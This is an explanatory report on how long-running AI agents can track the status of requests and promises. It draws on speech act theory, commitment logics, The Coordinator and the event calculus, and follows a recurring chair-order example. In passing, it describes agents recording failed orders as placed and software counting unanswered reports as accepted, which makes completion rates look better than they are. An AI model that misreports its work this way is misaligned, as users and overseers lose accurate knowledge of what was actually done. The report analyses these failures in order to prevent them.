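# Tracking the status of promises and tasks in long-running AI agents

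## What counts as an open promise or task for an AI agent?

An AI agent that works for someone over days or weeks receives requests from its user and makes promises in reply. It carries out some within minutes. Others wait for a date or an event, and the user may change or withdraw them in the meantime. Tracking their status means recording which ones the agent still has to carry out, which it has finished, and which the user has cancelled or replaced. Philosophers and computer scientists developed much of the vocabulary for this before language-model agents existed, in speech act theory and in later work on commitments between software agents.

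### Agents, sessions and stored memory

The agents in this report run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and can only produce more text. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model outputs a request for an action, such as searching a mailbox or placing an order. Other software performs the action and returns the result to the model for use in the next step. The software that runs this loop, called the harness, also supplies the model's tools and selects the text the model receives at each step.

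That text is the context. A model can use only what is in its context and what it learned in training. The maximum size of the context is called the context window. Anthropic reports that models recall information less reliably as the window fills, though the decline is gentler in some models, and expects this problem to persist in windows of any size.

A long job eventually exceeds the model's context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the history and the harness starts a fresh window from the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but omits redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. The designer of the procedure has to guess what later steps will need. A remark like "but wait for the budget" may seem unimportant at the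 time but matter a week later. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's description of its hosted service for long-running agents, adds that an agent can recover compacted messages only if the system stored them elsewhere.

A session is one continuous run of an agent. (Anthropic's hosted service uses the word for the stored log of such a run.) An ordinary conversation does not change the model, so the model keeps no record of what happened once the session ends and its context is gone. As Anthropic put it in a post quoted by VentureBeat, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The agent or its harness must therefore store or pass along any information from earlier sessions that the next one will need.

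This stored memory takes many forms. In one experiment, Anthropic had a first agent break a product specification into a task list. A second agent then worked through the list one feature at a time, leaving written material for the next session. A Claude model playing Pokémon kept a running tally of its training steps and the levels gained towards a target, and read its notes after each reset. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) describes a feature, announced in May 2026, that lets agents review recent events and choose which memories to store for later work.

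*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, contrasts agents that reset after every task with agents whose behaviour depends on what earlier sessions left behind. A customer-support agent that carries one case through many sessions is of the second kind, even if it sits idle between them. The survey also distinguishes ordinary memories from records that control action, such as permissions, triggers and ledgers of open commitments. These records can set off a purchase months after anyone last looked at them.

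### Requests and promises as speech acts

Whether a sentence in an agent's store obliges it to do anything depends on what the speaker was doing with the words. In lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin drew attention to utterances that perform an action, such as promising or appointing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* separates the content of an utterance from its force. "Shut the door", "The door is shut" and "Is the door shut?" have the same content, that the door is shut, but they differ in force because the first is a command, the second an assertion and the third a question.

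Austin's classes overlapped badly, and in 1975 John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* replaced them with a classification based mainly on the purpose of each act. Four of Searle's five classes bear on tasks. Directives are attempts to get the hearer to do something, from a mild suggestion to an order ("Please order 40 chairs once the budget is approved"). Commissives commit the speaker to a future course of action ("I'll order them as soon as it is"). Assertives, which Searle called representatives, commit the speaker to something being the case ("The order has gone through"). Declarations bring about what they state ("I resign", "You're fired"). The fifth class, expressives, covers acts such as thanks and apologies, which don't change a task's status.

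Searle borrowed an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists match. Suppose the man takes pork chops instead of the bacon on his list, and the detective mistakenly writes "bacon". The detective can correct his mistake by changing the word, but the shopper cannot, because his list was meant to determine what he took. Directives and commissives work like the shopper's list, and assertives work like the detective's. An agent's notes usually contain both kinds of entry, so "40 chairs" could mean chairs to buy or chairs already bought.

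People use declarations to end tasks. "Forget the chairs" ends a request immediately, provided that the request was the user's to end. Most declarations work only if the speaker has the right position in some institution. A passer-by who announces a new name for a ship, for example, has not renamed it. An agent's "the chairs are ordered" is an assertion, not a declaration, and it may be false. The computer scientist Munindar Singh (1999) made the same distinction for software agents in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*. The parties can create or cancel a commitment by saying the right thing, but the one who owes the result generally cannot fulfil it by saying it is done, unless the commitment was to say something, such as a promised reminder.

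### What a commitment consists of

Singh (1999) defines a commitment as a four-place relation, C(x, y, G, p), in which a debtor x owes something to a creditor y. G is the group whose rules apply and which would settle a dispute, and p is the condition that must come true. If an agent agrees to order 40 chairs for its user, the agent is the debtor, the user is the creditor, G is the company they both work for, and p is that 40 chairs are on order. The colleagues who will sit on the chairs benefit, but they are not creditors. Similarly, in Singh's example, a shipper who agrees with a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer has a commitment to the merchant, not the customer.

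Promises and accepted tasks both fit this form. It is less clear whether a bare request does. Searle considered whether requests obligate the hearer and could not make the analysis work. Singh holds that a directive presupposes a commitment by the hearer to do as told, and that it creates a specific new commitment when it succeeds. The two views lead to much the same result when an agent takes instructions from its own user, but they differ when a stranger emails the agent asking it to buy chairs. That email is a directive, but the agent has no general commitment to obey strangers, so it owes nothing until it agrees or its user tells it to comply. Agreement is one step in a longer exchange, which *Accomplishment*, in Communications of the ACM, reduces to request, promise, delivery and acceptance.

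The condition p corresponds to what writers on workflow call the condition of satisfaction, which is what must be true for the creditor to count the commitment as fulfilled. Singh wants this judged by the state of the world, not by what the debtor believes, though the condition may mention someone's state of mind. Committing to make the sky green differs from committing to make it look green to the creditor. Similarly, "place an order for 40 chairs" and "get us 40 chairs that people find comfortable" are different commitments, and an agent could fulfil the first one weeks before the second.

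Many commitments also have a trigger, the time or event at which they fall due. For the chairs, it is the approval of the budget. Singh's later essay *Commitments in multiagent systems* treats every commitment as conditional by default, with an antecedent (the trigger) and a consequent (the result). An unconditional commitment is the special case in which the antecedent is already true. The essay adds that the "if" is stronger than the material conditional of elementary logic. A material conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. Read that way, "if the budget is approved, 40 chairs are on order" would be true before anyone approved the budget, and the agent would have kept its promise by doing nothing.

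A commitment is open from the moment the agent takes it on, including any time before its trigger, when the agent only has to keep track of it. It stays open until the agent fulfils it, someone entitled to cancel it does so, or a later commitment supersedes it by replacing all or part of it.

### Goals, plan steps, facts and standing rules

An agent's store will hold many entries that resemble commitments, and goals are the most similar. A cooperative agent normally adopts what it has promised as a goal, but Singh uses an overbooked flight to show that an agent can have a commitment without the matching goal. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats has a commitment to each ticket holder, but it cannot have the goal of boarding all of them. An agent can also have a goal that it has not promised to anyone, such as keeping furniture costs down.

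Steps in a plan are easy to confuse with the tasks they serve, because to-do lists tend to show both in the same format. Artificial intelligence research long used the word "commitment" for an agent's attachment to its own plan, which Singh calls psychological commitment to distinguish it from social commitment. If an agent asked to order chairs writes down "compare three suppliers" as a step, it may drop the comparison without asking anyone, provided nobody requested it, but it must still order the chairs.

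Someone has to carry out a commitment, whereas a remembered fact, such as the office having 28 desks, only needs correcting if it turns out to be wrong. A commitment also doesn't depend on what either party believes or remembers. In another of Singh's examples, Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, and the commitment holds even if Bianca never meant it and Alessia suspects as much. An agent that accepted a request last week therefore still owes the result, even if a new session starts with no record of the request.

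A standing rule, such as "ask before sending", is also a commitment of a sort, because the agent owes the user compliance, but no single act completes it. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, by Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, distinguishes maintenance commitments, which keep some state true, from achievement commitments, which bring about a result. Standing rules fit the first category fairly well. An agent that stores "ask before sending" as a task will mark it complete after asking once. If it stores a one-time promise to buy chairs when the budget is approved as a standing rule, it will buy more at every approval. An agent's private habits for getting things done are different from both kinds of commitment. Singh gives the example of a merchant who owes a customer a cello string and may have a policy of shipping the oldest one in stock. The customer has a claim to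 the string but not to the policy.

### The chairs, from Monday to Thursday

The chair order illustrates these distinctions over four days. On each day, the condition of satisfaction is that the agent has placed an order for the right number of chairs.

| Day | What happens | What the agent owes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The user asks for 40 chairs once the budget is approved. The agent agrees and stores a note: "order 40 chairs". | An order for 40 chairs, not yet due |
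| Tuesday | The user changes the number to 30. Nobody edits the note. | An order for 30 chairs, not yet due |
| Wednesday | The company approves the budget and the agent orders 30 chairs. | Nothing more |
| Thursday | A new session starts and finds the note "order 40 chairs". | Nothing more |

On Thursday the agent may trust the note and order 40 more chairs, which would leave the company with 70. It would be acting on a closed task, because Tuesday's instruction superseded the order for 40 and Wednesday's purchase fulfilled the order for 30. The agent could have made the same error on Wednesday if the session that learned of the approval had followed Monday's note and ordered 40 chairs instead of 30.

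The opposite error is dropping an open task. If the agent had stored no note on Monday, the session that received the news of the budget might have had no record of the chairs, and nobody would have ordered them. An agent could also misread Tuesday's message as cancelling the purchase. If the supplier's website had rejected Wednesday's order but the agent had recorded it as placed, the agent would have skipped the task on Thursday even though it was still open and due.

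A crude fix for either error makes the other more likely. An agent that ignores every note from earlier sessions will never order the chairs twice because of an old note, but it will also miss every promise triggered after the session in which it was made. A test that counts only one of the errors can therefore give a bad agent a good score.

Monday's note is still an accurate record, because the user did ask for 40 chairs and no later event can change that. But each later message, purchase or refusal can change what the agent owes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same feature of promises. If someone makes a promise on Monday, the other party may release them from it on Wednesday, and it then stops being binding even though it was still made. An agent that searches its memory store for "chairs" could therefore retrieve Monday's note word for word and still make the wrong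 purchase. Ding and colleagues warn that a memory system can score perfectly on recall and still be unsafe if nothing limits what a retrieved item may authorise.

Even with the complete transcript of all four days, the agent would have to infer the order's status by connecting Monday's request, Tuesday's "make it 30" and Wednesday's purchase. If Tuesday's line were missing, the purchase of 30 would look ten chairs short. In a session where it could see none of the conversation, the agent would need only one accurate entry: 30 chairs, ordered on Wednesday, nothing outstanding.

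## How does speech-act theory follow a request from asking to acceptance?

Searle classified single utterances, but most tasks take several, with two parties taking turns. In the 1980s Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Fernando Flores, a former finance minister of Chile, worked out which utterances can follow which. They called the pattern the conversation for action. *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) presents it as a network of nine states joined by speech acts.

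"Conversation" has a broad sense here. A doctor who writes a treatment on a patient's form is in conversation with the nurse who will give it, even if the two never speak. Silence can also count as a move if both parties understand it as one.

### Nine states and the moves between them

A requester asks a performer to do something. The request has conditions of satisfaction, and the performer can promise to meet them, decline, or offer to meet different ones. The table uses Winograd's numbers for the states, and each arrow points to the state a move leads to.

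| State | Situation | Requester's moves | Performer's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody has asked for anything | Request → 2 | None |
| 2 | The request awaits an answer | Withdraw → 8 | Promise → 3; counter-offer → 6; decline → 8 |
| 3 | The performer has promised | Withdraw → 9 | Report completion → 4; renege → 7 |
| 4 | The performer has reported completion | Declare satisfied → 5; decline the report → 3; withdraw → 9 | None |
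| 5 | The requester is satisfied | Closed | Closed |
| 6 | A counter-offer awaits an answer | Accept → 3; counter again → 2; reject → 8 | Withdraw the offer → 8 |
| 7 | The performer has broken off after promising | Closed | Closed |
| 8 | The conversation ended before any promise | Closed | Closed |
| 9 | The requester has withdrawn after a promise | Closed | Closed |

Only the performer can report completion, and only the requester can declare satisfaction. Either can back out after a promise, and each case has its own end state, which shows who backed out. Winograd adds that either party may propose changed conditions at any point. He leaves out disputes about the conversation itself ("You can't order me to do that!") and the consequences of breaking a promise. The network also doesn't include the work itself, so placing an order for chairs changes no state until someone reports or notices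 it.

On the normal path, a user asks an agent for 30 chairs (state 2) and the agent says it will order them (state 3). It places the order and tells the user (state 4). The user opens the order, finds the right chairs and thanks the agent (state 5). If the agent orders bar stools instead, the user can decline the report. The conversation then returns to state 3, and the agent is still committed to ordering the chairs.

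*Dialogue and Action*, a blog post that adapts the diagram for writing game dialogue, includes two short scenes that end before the request is fulfilled. In one, Alice asks Boris to put the kettle on, and he says he has no time because he is leaving for his train. The conversation closes in state 8, and Boris never made a commitment. In the other, Boris says "OK", but Alice then decides to have a bath first and cancels. This releases Boris from his promise and closes the conversation in state 9. If he had said "OK" and then left for his train, he would have reneged, and Alice would have had grounds for complaint.

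### Why the performer's report does not close the request

When the performer reports that a job is complete, the report is only an assertion. The requester accepts the work by declaring "That's what I wanted," and only the requester can make that declaration. Until then, the performer considers the job finished but the requester has not yet agreed.

Winograd has the requester decide whether a request has been satisfied because the conditions of satisfaction "exist in the listening", so each party may interpret them differently. A doctor who orders a drug by its brand name may or may not accept an equivalent generic, depending on standard practice and local regulations. A nurse who gives the generic could honestly report that the patient has had the drug, and the doctor could still object. In *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction*, Flores, Graves and colleagues give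 the example of "Meet me tomorrow at two o'clock", which states the time but leaves the place to shared understanding.

This fits awkwardly with Singh's view that the state of the world decides fulfilment. The two accounts are compatible if fulfilment depends on whether the chairs have been ordered, while acceptance is a step in the conversation. A user who thanks an agent for an order that never went through has closed the conversation, but no chairs are on order. An agent that ordered the right chairs has fulfilled its commitment even if the user is on holiday and hasn't read the report. A system that tracks tasks therefore has to record separately whether the result exists and whether the requester has accepted it.

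Winograd also distinguishes completion from satisfaction. A conversation is complete when neither party is waiting for the other to do anything. Flores and colleagues point out that if a requester withdraws a request, the conversation is complete even though nobody satisfied the request.

### What is lost in a list of "done" and "not done"

If an agent's store holds only a tick box for each task, a tick could mean that the agent has reported the work as done or that the user has accepted it. If the user later sends the work back, the agent has to remove the tick, and the store then looks as if nobody had attempted the task.

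An empty box is even more ambiguous. It could mean that the agent hasn't answered a request, that the user hasn't answered a counter-offer, that the agent hasn't yet kept a promise, or that the user withdrew the task before it was done. An agent that finds "chairs: not done" may order chairs that its user cancelled last week. Ticking cancelled tasks to clear them off the list prevents that error, but the list then shows the chairs as bought, and someone will eventually look for them.

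A tick box also doesn't show whose turn it is. Flores, Ludlow and colleagues, who invented The Coordinator, an email program built on the conversation for action, solved this by recording what each conversation still lacked and who had to supply it. Their patent, *Method and apparatus for structuring and managing human communications*, calls these gaps incompletions and marks each with a dated token. When Alex asks Robin for a new budget, the program stores one token for Robin's reply and another for the budget, each with its own date, so Robin can be late in answering without being late with the budget. A conversation is closed when no tokens remain. If Alex sends a "Thank you", the program clears them all.

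The patent also covers delegation. If Robin passes the request to someone else, the program opens a second conversation inside the first and keeps separate tokens for each. Robin then has a compound position, such as "promise, delegated". Similarly, an agent that asks a supplier or another agent for help may have accepted the helper's work and still owe its own user a result.

### The Coordinator put the network into email

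Action Technologies, where Flores worked, sold The Coordinator for IBM-compatible personal computers in the 1980s. Ordinary email programs of the time had one command for starting a message, but The Coordinator's menu offered "Request", "Offer" and an option for open-ended discussion. A user who chose "Request" named the recipient, gave a short heading and typed any text under the prompt "What is your request?" The program did not interpret the text, so two people who often had lunch together could use "Noon?" as a request.

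The program then asked for optional reply, completion and alert dates. Flores and colleagues illustrate them with a financial report needed for a meeting on Thursday. The completion date is the time of the meeting. The reply date must be early enough for the requester to get the figures another way if the answer is no.

When the recipient chose to answer, the program worked out the state of the conversation and listed only the moves open to that person. Someone with a new request could promise, counter-offer, decline, or report that the work was already finished. After promising, they no longer saw "Decline" but could report completion, or cancel with or without making a new promise. Other options left the state unchanged: an acknowledgement, an interim report, a free-form note, and "Commit-to-commit", which was for replies that promise an answer but not the work, such as "I'll let you know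 by Thursday if I can do it".

Because the program recorded the state of each conversation, users could search by status. "Missing my response" listed conversations in which someone was waiting for the user, and "My promises/offers" listed what the user had undertaken. The lists differ because a user who receives an offer needs to reply to it but has not promised anything. Closed conversations stayed hidden unless the user asked for them. Winograd describes this arrangement as a way to answer the question "What do I have to do now?", which an agent also needs to answer when it starts a new session.

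### ActionWorkflow, from proposal to satisfaction

Action Technologies later applied the idea to whole business processes. Medina-Mora, Winograd and colleagues (1992), in *The Action Workflow Approach to Workflow Management Technology*, reduce the network to a loop between a customer and a performer, who may work for the same organisation. The loop has four phases:

1. Proposal: the customer requests a result, or the performer offers one, on stated conditions.
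2. Agreement: the two settle the conditions and the dates.
3. Performance: the performer does the work and declares to the customer that it is complete.
4. Satisfaction: the customer declares that the result is satisfactory.

Medina-Mora and colleagues treat refusals, cancellations and renegotiations as additional actions that can occur at any phase, rather than as separate phases. They refer readers to the full network for details.

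In their worked example, a director of personnel asks a manager to run the review of a job candidate. The manager schedules the interviews before agreeing, so the promise can include a definite date. Each interviewer then gets a smaller loop, which ends with an evaluation form, and the software sends a reminder if the form is a day late. When all the forms are in, the software automatically declares the review complete and emails the director, who decides whether the review was satisfactory.

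In 1992 a program was already reporting completion, while a person still decided whether to accept the result. The designers began with people making every move and automated a move only where they could write a rule for it. It is easy to write a rule that checks whether all the interviewers have submitted their forms, but much harder to write one that checks whether the review was good enough to base a hiring decision on.

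Their software could also act when a loop closed. For example, it could cancel every unfinished subsidiary loop once the main one succeeded, failed or was cancelled. An agent needs a similar ability. If a user withdraws the request for chairs, the agent should also drop its own requests to suppliers for quotations.

### DEMO adds ways to take a move back

The nine-state network has no move out of state 5. If a user thanks the agent on Wednesday and discovers on Friday that the chairs are the wrong height, the user has to make a new request. The Coordinator's patent includes a partial remedy. One party can ask the other to reconsider, but only after someone has declined or cancelled.

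Jan Dietz's DEMO, a method for modelling organisations, goes further. *Confirmation Engine Design Based on PSI Theory* (Dvořák, Pergl and Kroha, 2015) describes its normal path as request, promise, state and accept, where "state" means to report the result. The performer may decline instead of promising, and the requester may reject instead of accepting. The parties can then try again or end the transaction without success. Either party may also try to revoke its own earlier request, promise, statement of the result or acceptance. If the other party allows it, the transaction returns to an earlier point.

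A revocation changes only the course of the transaction. The original act stays on record, as Monday's note about 40 chairs did. Some kinds of transaction do not allow revocation, and sometimes it is physically impossible, as in Dvořák and colleagues' example of a shredded document.

For an agent, revoking a report may be the most useful of the four. Suppose an agent tells its user that the chairs are on order, and an hour later the supplier rejects the payment. In Winograd's diagram, the user makes the next move but has no reason to doubt the report. DEMO lets the agent revoke the report, but requires the user's consent. That requirement makes sense for a promise, since the requester may be relying on it, but an agent that learns its report was wrong should correct it whether or not the user agrees to reopen the task.

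Dvořák and colleagues used the pattern in CoRiMa, a platform for banking software in which one user enters financial data and another has to approve the data before it reaches the risk system. The first user requests a decision from the second, so a refusal fulfils the request even though the first user wanted approval. Similarly, an agent asked to find out whether a supplier can deliver by June has finished its task when it correctly reports that the supplier can't.

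### Suchman's objection and Winograd's reply

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993) that a system like The Coordinator brings with it an agenda of discipline and control.

Studies of recorded conversation show that the listener's response helps shape what a speaker means, sometimes while the speaker is still talking. Using a fixed set of labels assumes that the meaning is settled before the speaker begins. John Bowers and John Churcher, whom Suchman cites, concluded that software which tracks conversations along standard paths risks unintentionally coercing its users. The Coordinator required users to label their own messages so that it didn't have to infer what they meant. Suchman objected that this assumes explicit labels are clearer and better than what people did before.

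The other strand concerns power. Suchman drew on a lecture by the sociologist Harvey Sacks about young drivers who called themselves "hotrodders". Adults had classed them as "teenagers", and by inventing their own category they took back some control over who belonged and how members should behave. In The Coordinator, by contrast, designers and managers chose the categories, and employees had to fit their dealings into them. The program also kept a record that people could later use to hold each other to account.

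Flores and colleagues had already conceded part of this in 1988. They reported that new users sometimes found the program regimented and thought a message marked "Request" sounded unfriendly. Labeling everything made it hard to suggest something tentatively and see how a colleague reacted. The developers of the Italian version were told to avoid the local word for "request" because "only the government requests". Winograd's own 1987 paper cites a study that supports Suchman's concern about ledgers. In that study, of a Norwegian hospital ward, Jens Kaasbøll noted that nurses could face lawsuits or punishment over mistakes, so they had an incentive to leave them out of patient records.

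Winograd's reply, *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* (1994), accepted the comparison with bookkeeping and used it as a defence. His grandfather ran a small business by putting customers' money into one pocket and paying suppliers out of it. That worked with an employee or two, but as the firm grew it needed regular accounts, partly because the tax authorities wanted more than someone's memory. Winograd argued that large, scattered organisations need a shared structure for promises for the same reason. He presented the theory as a basis for building tools, to be judged by whether the tools helped, rather than as a full description of human conversation.

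He also conceded that explicit records of commitments suit some settings better than others, that the people whose work is recorded have to take part in designing the records, and that it is dangerous to believe any record captures everything that matters to them.

Suchman (1995) replied in *Speech Acts and Voices* that she was questioning who defines categories, for whom, and whose idea of effectiveness they serve, rather than objecting to categories as such. She acknowledged that she had based her criticism on the designers' writings and had not studied The Coordinator in use.

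Evidence on its use is limited on both sides. Winograd reported much greater success with engineering change orders in a large manufacturing division than with researchers in a telecommunications laboratory, but he gave no figures. He reasoned that structure helps where people already use forms for their work and feels like an imposition where they are used to informal email. Flores and colleagues similarly found that The Coordinator did best where people were confident of their position and knew which requests they could safely refuse. Suchman cited field reports from 1986 and 1990 in which users took up some features and ignored others. This evidence suggests that labelled conversations work better for routine, formal tasks, but it doesn't show that they made people keep more promises. Peter Jones, looking back in *Interactions* magazine, wrote that criticism of the conversation model cut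 short the influence of the whole approach.

### When the performer is software

Suchman feared that managers would surveil the employees who perform the work. That concern mostly does not apply when the performer is an agent, but the requester is still a person. A ledger of the agent's promises may show what each employee asked for, when they asked and how often they sent work back, and an employer could use it to monitor them. Suchman also asked who defines the categories, and that question still applies. The company that supplies an agent usually decides what its software counts as finished. If the software counts every unanswered report as accepted, the agent's completion rate will make its work look better than it is.

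The objection about talk is stronger for language-model agents. Winograd and Flores left interpreting language to people, and their program handled only the labels that people chose. Users of a language-model agent write ordinary sentences, and the model has to decide which are requests. Flores and colleagues observed that "It's cold in here" is a request in some situations and a plain remark in others. Similarly, a user who writes "the meeting-room chairs are falling apart" may want new ones or may just be complaining. An agent that misreads the message may buy chairs nobody wanted or never start a task the user requested.

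If a request is unclear, the agent can ask about it. Winograd calls this a conversation for clarification. For example, a nurse told to give a patient a drug might ask, "Right now, or with the morning meds?" But asking about every remark would bring back the regimentation that users of The Coordinator disliked.

The performer's words can be just as vague. In *Dialogue and Action*, Alice asks Boris for the mugs and he answers that his phone is ringing and he'll get them in a second, which could be a promise or a polite refusal. An agent's "I'll look into it" is just as ambiguous. But an agent has an advantage over office workers because it can label its own moves while the user writes normally. It can reply "I'll order 30 chairs when the budget is approved" and store that sentence as a promise with a trigger. The user only has to object if the agent has misunderstood.

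A labelled record can still be incomplete. On Kaasbøll's ward, some medicines were missing from a patient's card. The nurse explained that someone had erased them only because the child had been in intensive care for a few days, and that the staff knew the child would still get them. The card worked because the staff knew things that were not on it. A new agent session may have only the written record, and from a card like this it would probably conclude that the medicines had been stopped.

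Acceptance is hardest to judge when the requester says nothing. According to Winograd, people may assume the requester is satisfied if enough time passes without a complaint. On the hospital ward, the doctor accepts a nurse's report by reviewing the records at the next visit and raising no objection. The doctor's silence indicates acceptance because the doctor has seen the records, but an agent's user may never have opened the report or may be unable to check the result. Silence is therefore reasonable evidence of acceptance only if the user has probably seen the result and could easily have objected.

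The agent's silence is ambiguous too. Flores and colleagues note that people sometimes promise by saying nothing, when both parties understand the silence as a promise. A user who gets no reply to a request may assume the agent is working on it, even if the message arrived after the session had ended.

Asking users to explicitly accept every small task would be tedious, but a system can do without this if it keeps "reported, no answer yet" as a separate status. It could prompt the user about important results, as ActionWorkflow prompted the personnel director, and close minor tasks after a set time with a note that nobody confirmed them. In the meantime, the agent should be ready to correct the work but should not treat it as undone and repeat it, which would mean ordering the chairs twice.

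## How can a commitment's status be worked out from events?

An agent that finds the note "order 40 chairs" can look for a status an earlier session wrote beside it, or it can work out the status from what has happened. For example, the user may have asked for the chairs, the agent agreed, the company approved the budget and the supplier took the order. Each of these events changes what the agent owes, and a program can compute the change. Computer scientists have developed rules for doing this since the late 1990s, mostly for programs that trade with each other on behalf of different companies.

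### Six operations and who may perform them

*Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) represents a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), as most later papers do. The antecedent is the trigger, and the consequent is the promised result. This notation leaves out the group in Singh's 1999 version, though the group's rules may still apply. On Tuesday evening, the chair order is C(agent, user, budget approved, order placed for 30 chairs).

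Singh listed six operations on commitments in 1999, and Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, restated them as events.

| Operation | Effect | Who may perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor takes on the commitment | Debtor |
| Discharge | The promised result comes about, which ends the commitment | Debtor |
| Cancel | The debtor backs out, usually taking on another commitment as compensation | Debtor, within the group's rules |
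| Release | The debtor no longer owes the result, and has neither succeeded nor failed | Creditor or group |
| Delegate | Another agent takes the debtor's place | New debtor or group (1999); current debtor (2002) |
| Assign | Another party takes the creditor's place | Creditor or group |

The two papers differ on delegation. If an agent could unilaterally pass the chair order to a purchasing program, its user might have to chase a program they had never heard of. In the course slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2019) avoids this by keeping the original debtor ultimately responsible.

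Cancellation rules can range from never letting the debtor cancel to letting it cancel at will. Singh thought most interesting cases lay in between, such as a commitment that the debtor may cancel only after another commitment has been cancelled. For example, an agent might be allowed to cancel a delivery slot only after the user has cancelled the chairs.

### The life cycle of a commitment

A commitment is conditional until its antecedent, the condition that triggers it, becomes true. It is then detached, meaning the debtor owes the result unconditionally. The commitment is discharged if the result comes about before the deadline and violated if it does not.

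The antecedent can also have a deadline, and the commitment expires if the antecedent is still false when that deadline passes. The creditor can release the debtor, or the debtor can cancel the commitment, before or after the antecedent becomes true. An open commitment is therefore either conditional or detached.

The result may also come before the trigger. Singh points out that a commitment need not be detached before it is discharged. If the agent orders 30 chairs on Tuesday night, before anyone has approved the budget, it has discharged its commitment to order them. The user would still have reason to complain, because "once the budget is approved" probably also meant "don't spend the money before then". That is a separate commitment, and an agent that stores only the promise to buy chairs has no record that it broke this second one.

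### The event calculus

To compute which commitments hold at a given time, Yolum and Singh used the event calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. It deals with conditions that can be true at some times and false at others, called fluents. Events start fluents and end them. The central rule, slightly simplified, is:

HoldsAt(f, t₂) ← Happens(e, t₁) ∧ Initiates(e, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬Clipped(t₁, f, t₂)

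A fluent f holds at time t₂ if an event e started it at an earlier time t₁ and no event ended it in between. "Clipped" means that such an ending event has occurred.

Yolum and Singh treat each commitment as a fluent. The agent's agreement on Monday starts the commitment, which persists until an event ends it. A week of silence, a compaction or the end of a session does not end the commitment, because no rule lists any of these as an ending event.

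Conditional commitments need two more rules. If the condition becomes true, an unconditional commitment to bring about the result replaces the conditional one. If the result comes about first, the conditional commitment ends and nothing replaces it.

These rules describe what each event does without fixing the order of events, whereas in the conversation for action a fixed network determines which move can follow which. Yolum and Singh's example is NetBill, a protocol for selling goods online in which the customer normally asks for a quote, accepts it, receives encrypted goods and then pays for the key. Their version also lets a merchant send the goods before the customer has accepted anything, as software companies do with trial copies, and the merchant's message has the same meaning wherever it comes in the sequence.

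They call a run of a protocol complete when no unconditional commitment is pending. An agent could use this test before it reports that a job is finished, but the test doesn't count conditional commitments. On Tuesday evening nothing unconditional is pending, so the job would pass the test even though the agent still has a conditional commitment about the chairs.

### Tracking status as events arrive

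A program that uses the basic event calculus has to redo all its reasoning each time it needs an answer after a new event. In *Commitment Tracking via the Reactive Event Calculus*, Chesani, Mello and colleagues built a version that stores the period during which each fluent holds and updates these periods as events arrive. They proved that it derives all and only the answers that follow from the rules and the event log.

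They proved two further results for events that arrive in time order. Each log gives exactly one set of periods, so two sessions that apply the same rules to the same log will get the same periods. The answers are also irrevocable. A new event can end a period that is still running or start another, but it can't change what the program has already computed about the past. This requires rules under which an event can't affect a commitment's status at earlier times.

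An agent's events don't always arrive in order. Suppose a user emails a cancellation on Monday night, but the agent reads it on Tuesday afternoon, after placing the order that morning. The agent then has to revise its account of Tuesday morning, but it has already acted on the incorrect version. The proofs also depend on the log being complete. If an event is missing, a program can reason correctly from the log and still get the status wrong.

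Chesani and colleagues illustrate their method with a supplier who promises to send a technician within three days of a printer breaking down and to pay $10 for each day of delay. The printer breaks on day 12, so the technician is due by day 15. On day 16 an external clock sends the program a tick, and the program marks the repair as partially violated. The technician's arrival on day 19 ends the repair commitment and creates a new one to pay $40.

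The clock matters because only events change a status in this system. Without a tick between the deadline and the technician's arrival, the program would have recorded no violation and created no penalty. An agent that runs only when someone writes to it has the same weakness, so its harness needs to wake it when a deadline passes.

Chesani and colleagues chose to keep the repair commitment in force after the deadline, which makes sense because a broken printer still needs fixing. A promise to order flowers for a wedding would need a different rule, because the flowers would be of no use after the wedding.

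Few people had adopted these methods by 2012, when Chesani, Mello and colleagues wrote in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus* that the take-up of social commitments was "yet to come". They blamed shortcomings in the existing languages and proposed a more expressive one.

### A purchase worked through by time points

Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, turned the calculation into a database search. The database holds events, and a query finds all the commitments in a given state, such as every violated one. King, Günay and colleagues (2017), in *Tosca*, give an example in this language, in which a merchant commits to supplying a customer:

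- A quote creates the commitment.
- A payment within 10 time points of the quote detaches it.
- A shipment within 5 time points of the payment discharges it.

The shipping deadline is counted from the payment, not the quote. If the merchant sends a quote at time 0 and the customer pays at time 6, the goods are due by time 11. The formal definition excludes the end of each interval, so a payment at exactly time 10 would be too late.

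| Events | Status at time 3 | Status at time 8 | Status at time 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote at 0, payment at 6, shipment at 9 | Conditional | Detached | Discharged |
| Quote at 0, payment at 6, no shipment | Conditional | Detached | Violated |
| Quote at 0, no payment | Conditional | Conditional | Expired |

The program computes these statuses from the times of the events, so nobody has to enter them. In the second row, a shipment at time 13 would not discharge the commitment, whereas the late repair in the printer example did. The results differ only because the designers chose different rules.

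The merchant and the customer each have their own log, so they can reach different conclusions about a commitment's status. Suppose the customer pays into an escrow account and nobody tells the merchant. The commitment is detached according to the customer's log but still conditional according to the merchant's, and the merchant may miss the shipping deadline without knowing there was one. Tosca takes a set of commitments and computes which messages the parties need to forward to each other to prevent this.

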